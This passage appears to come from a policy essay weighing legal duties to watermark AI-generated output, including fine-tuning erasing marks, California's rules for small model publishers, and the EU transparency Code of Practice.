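A legal duty to mark output can also help when a watermark is lost by accident. A business that fine-tunes a model might erase the watermark without noticing, and the duty gives it a reason to check for the mark and restore it. This could keep marks in a large amount of ordinary text, though it would not stop people who remove them on purpose.

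The Build argues against California's approach. A hobbyist who posts a modified image model now has the same basic duties as a large company, while anyone who wants unmarked pictures can remove the disclosure. Examining each model would cost too much, so hosting sites may respond to the 2027 rule with broad filters or by blocking California, and harmless models could then disappear along with harmful ones.

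Some rules reduce this burden. A small provider in California can direct users to somebody else's verification tool instead of building one. The European Commission reports in *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* that about half of the Code's signatories are small or recently founded companies. This suggests the Code isn't only for large firms, although some may have signed because proving compliance another way would be harder.

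The case for requiring marks on output is strongest for companies that run models for the public, because they produce a lot of text and images, they control the program that adds the mark, and regulators can find them. Requiring the same of everyone who publishes weights is a greater burden for each image or text marked, because many publishers are small and the people who download their models can remove the mark.
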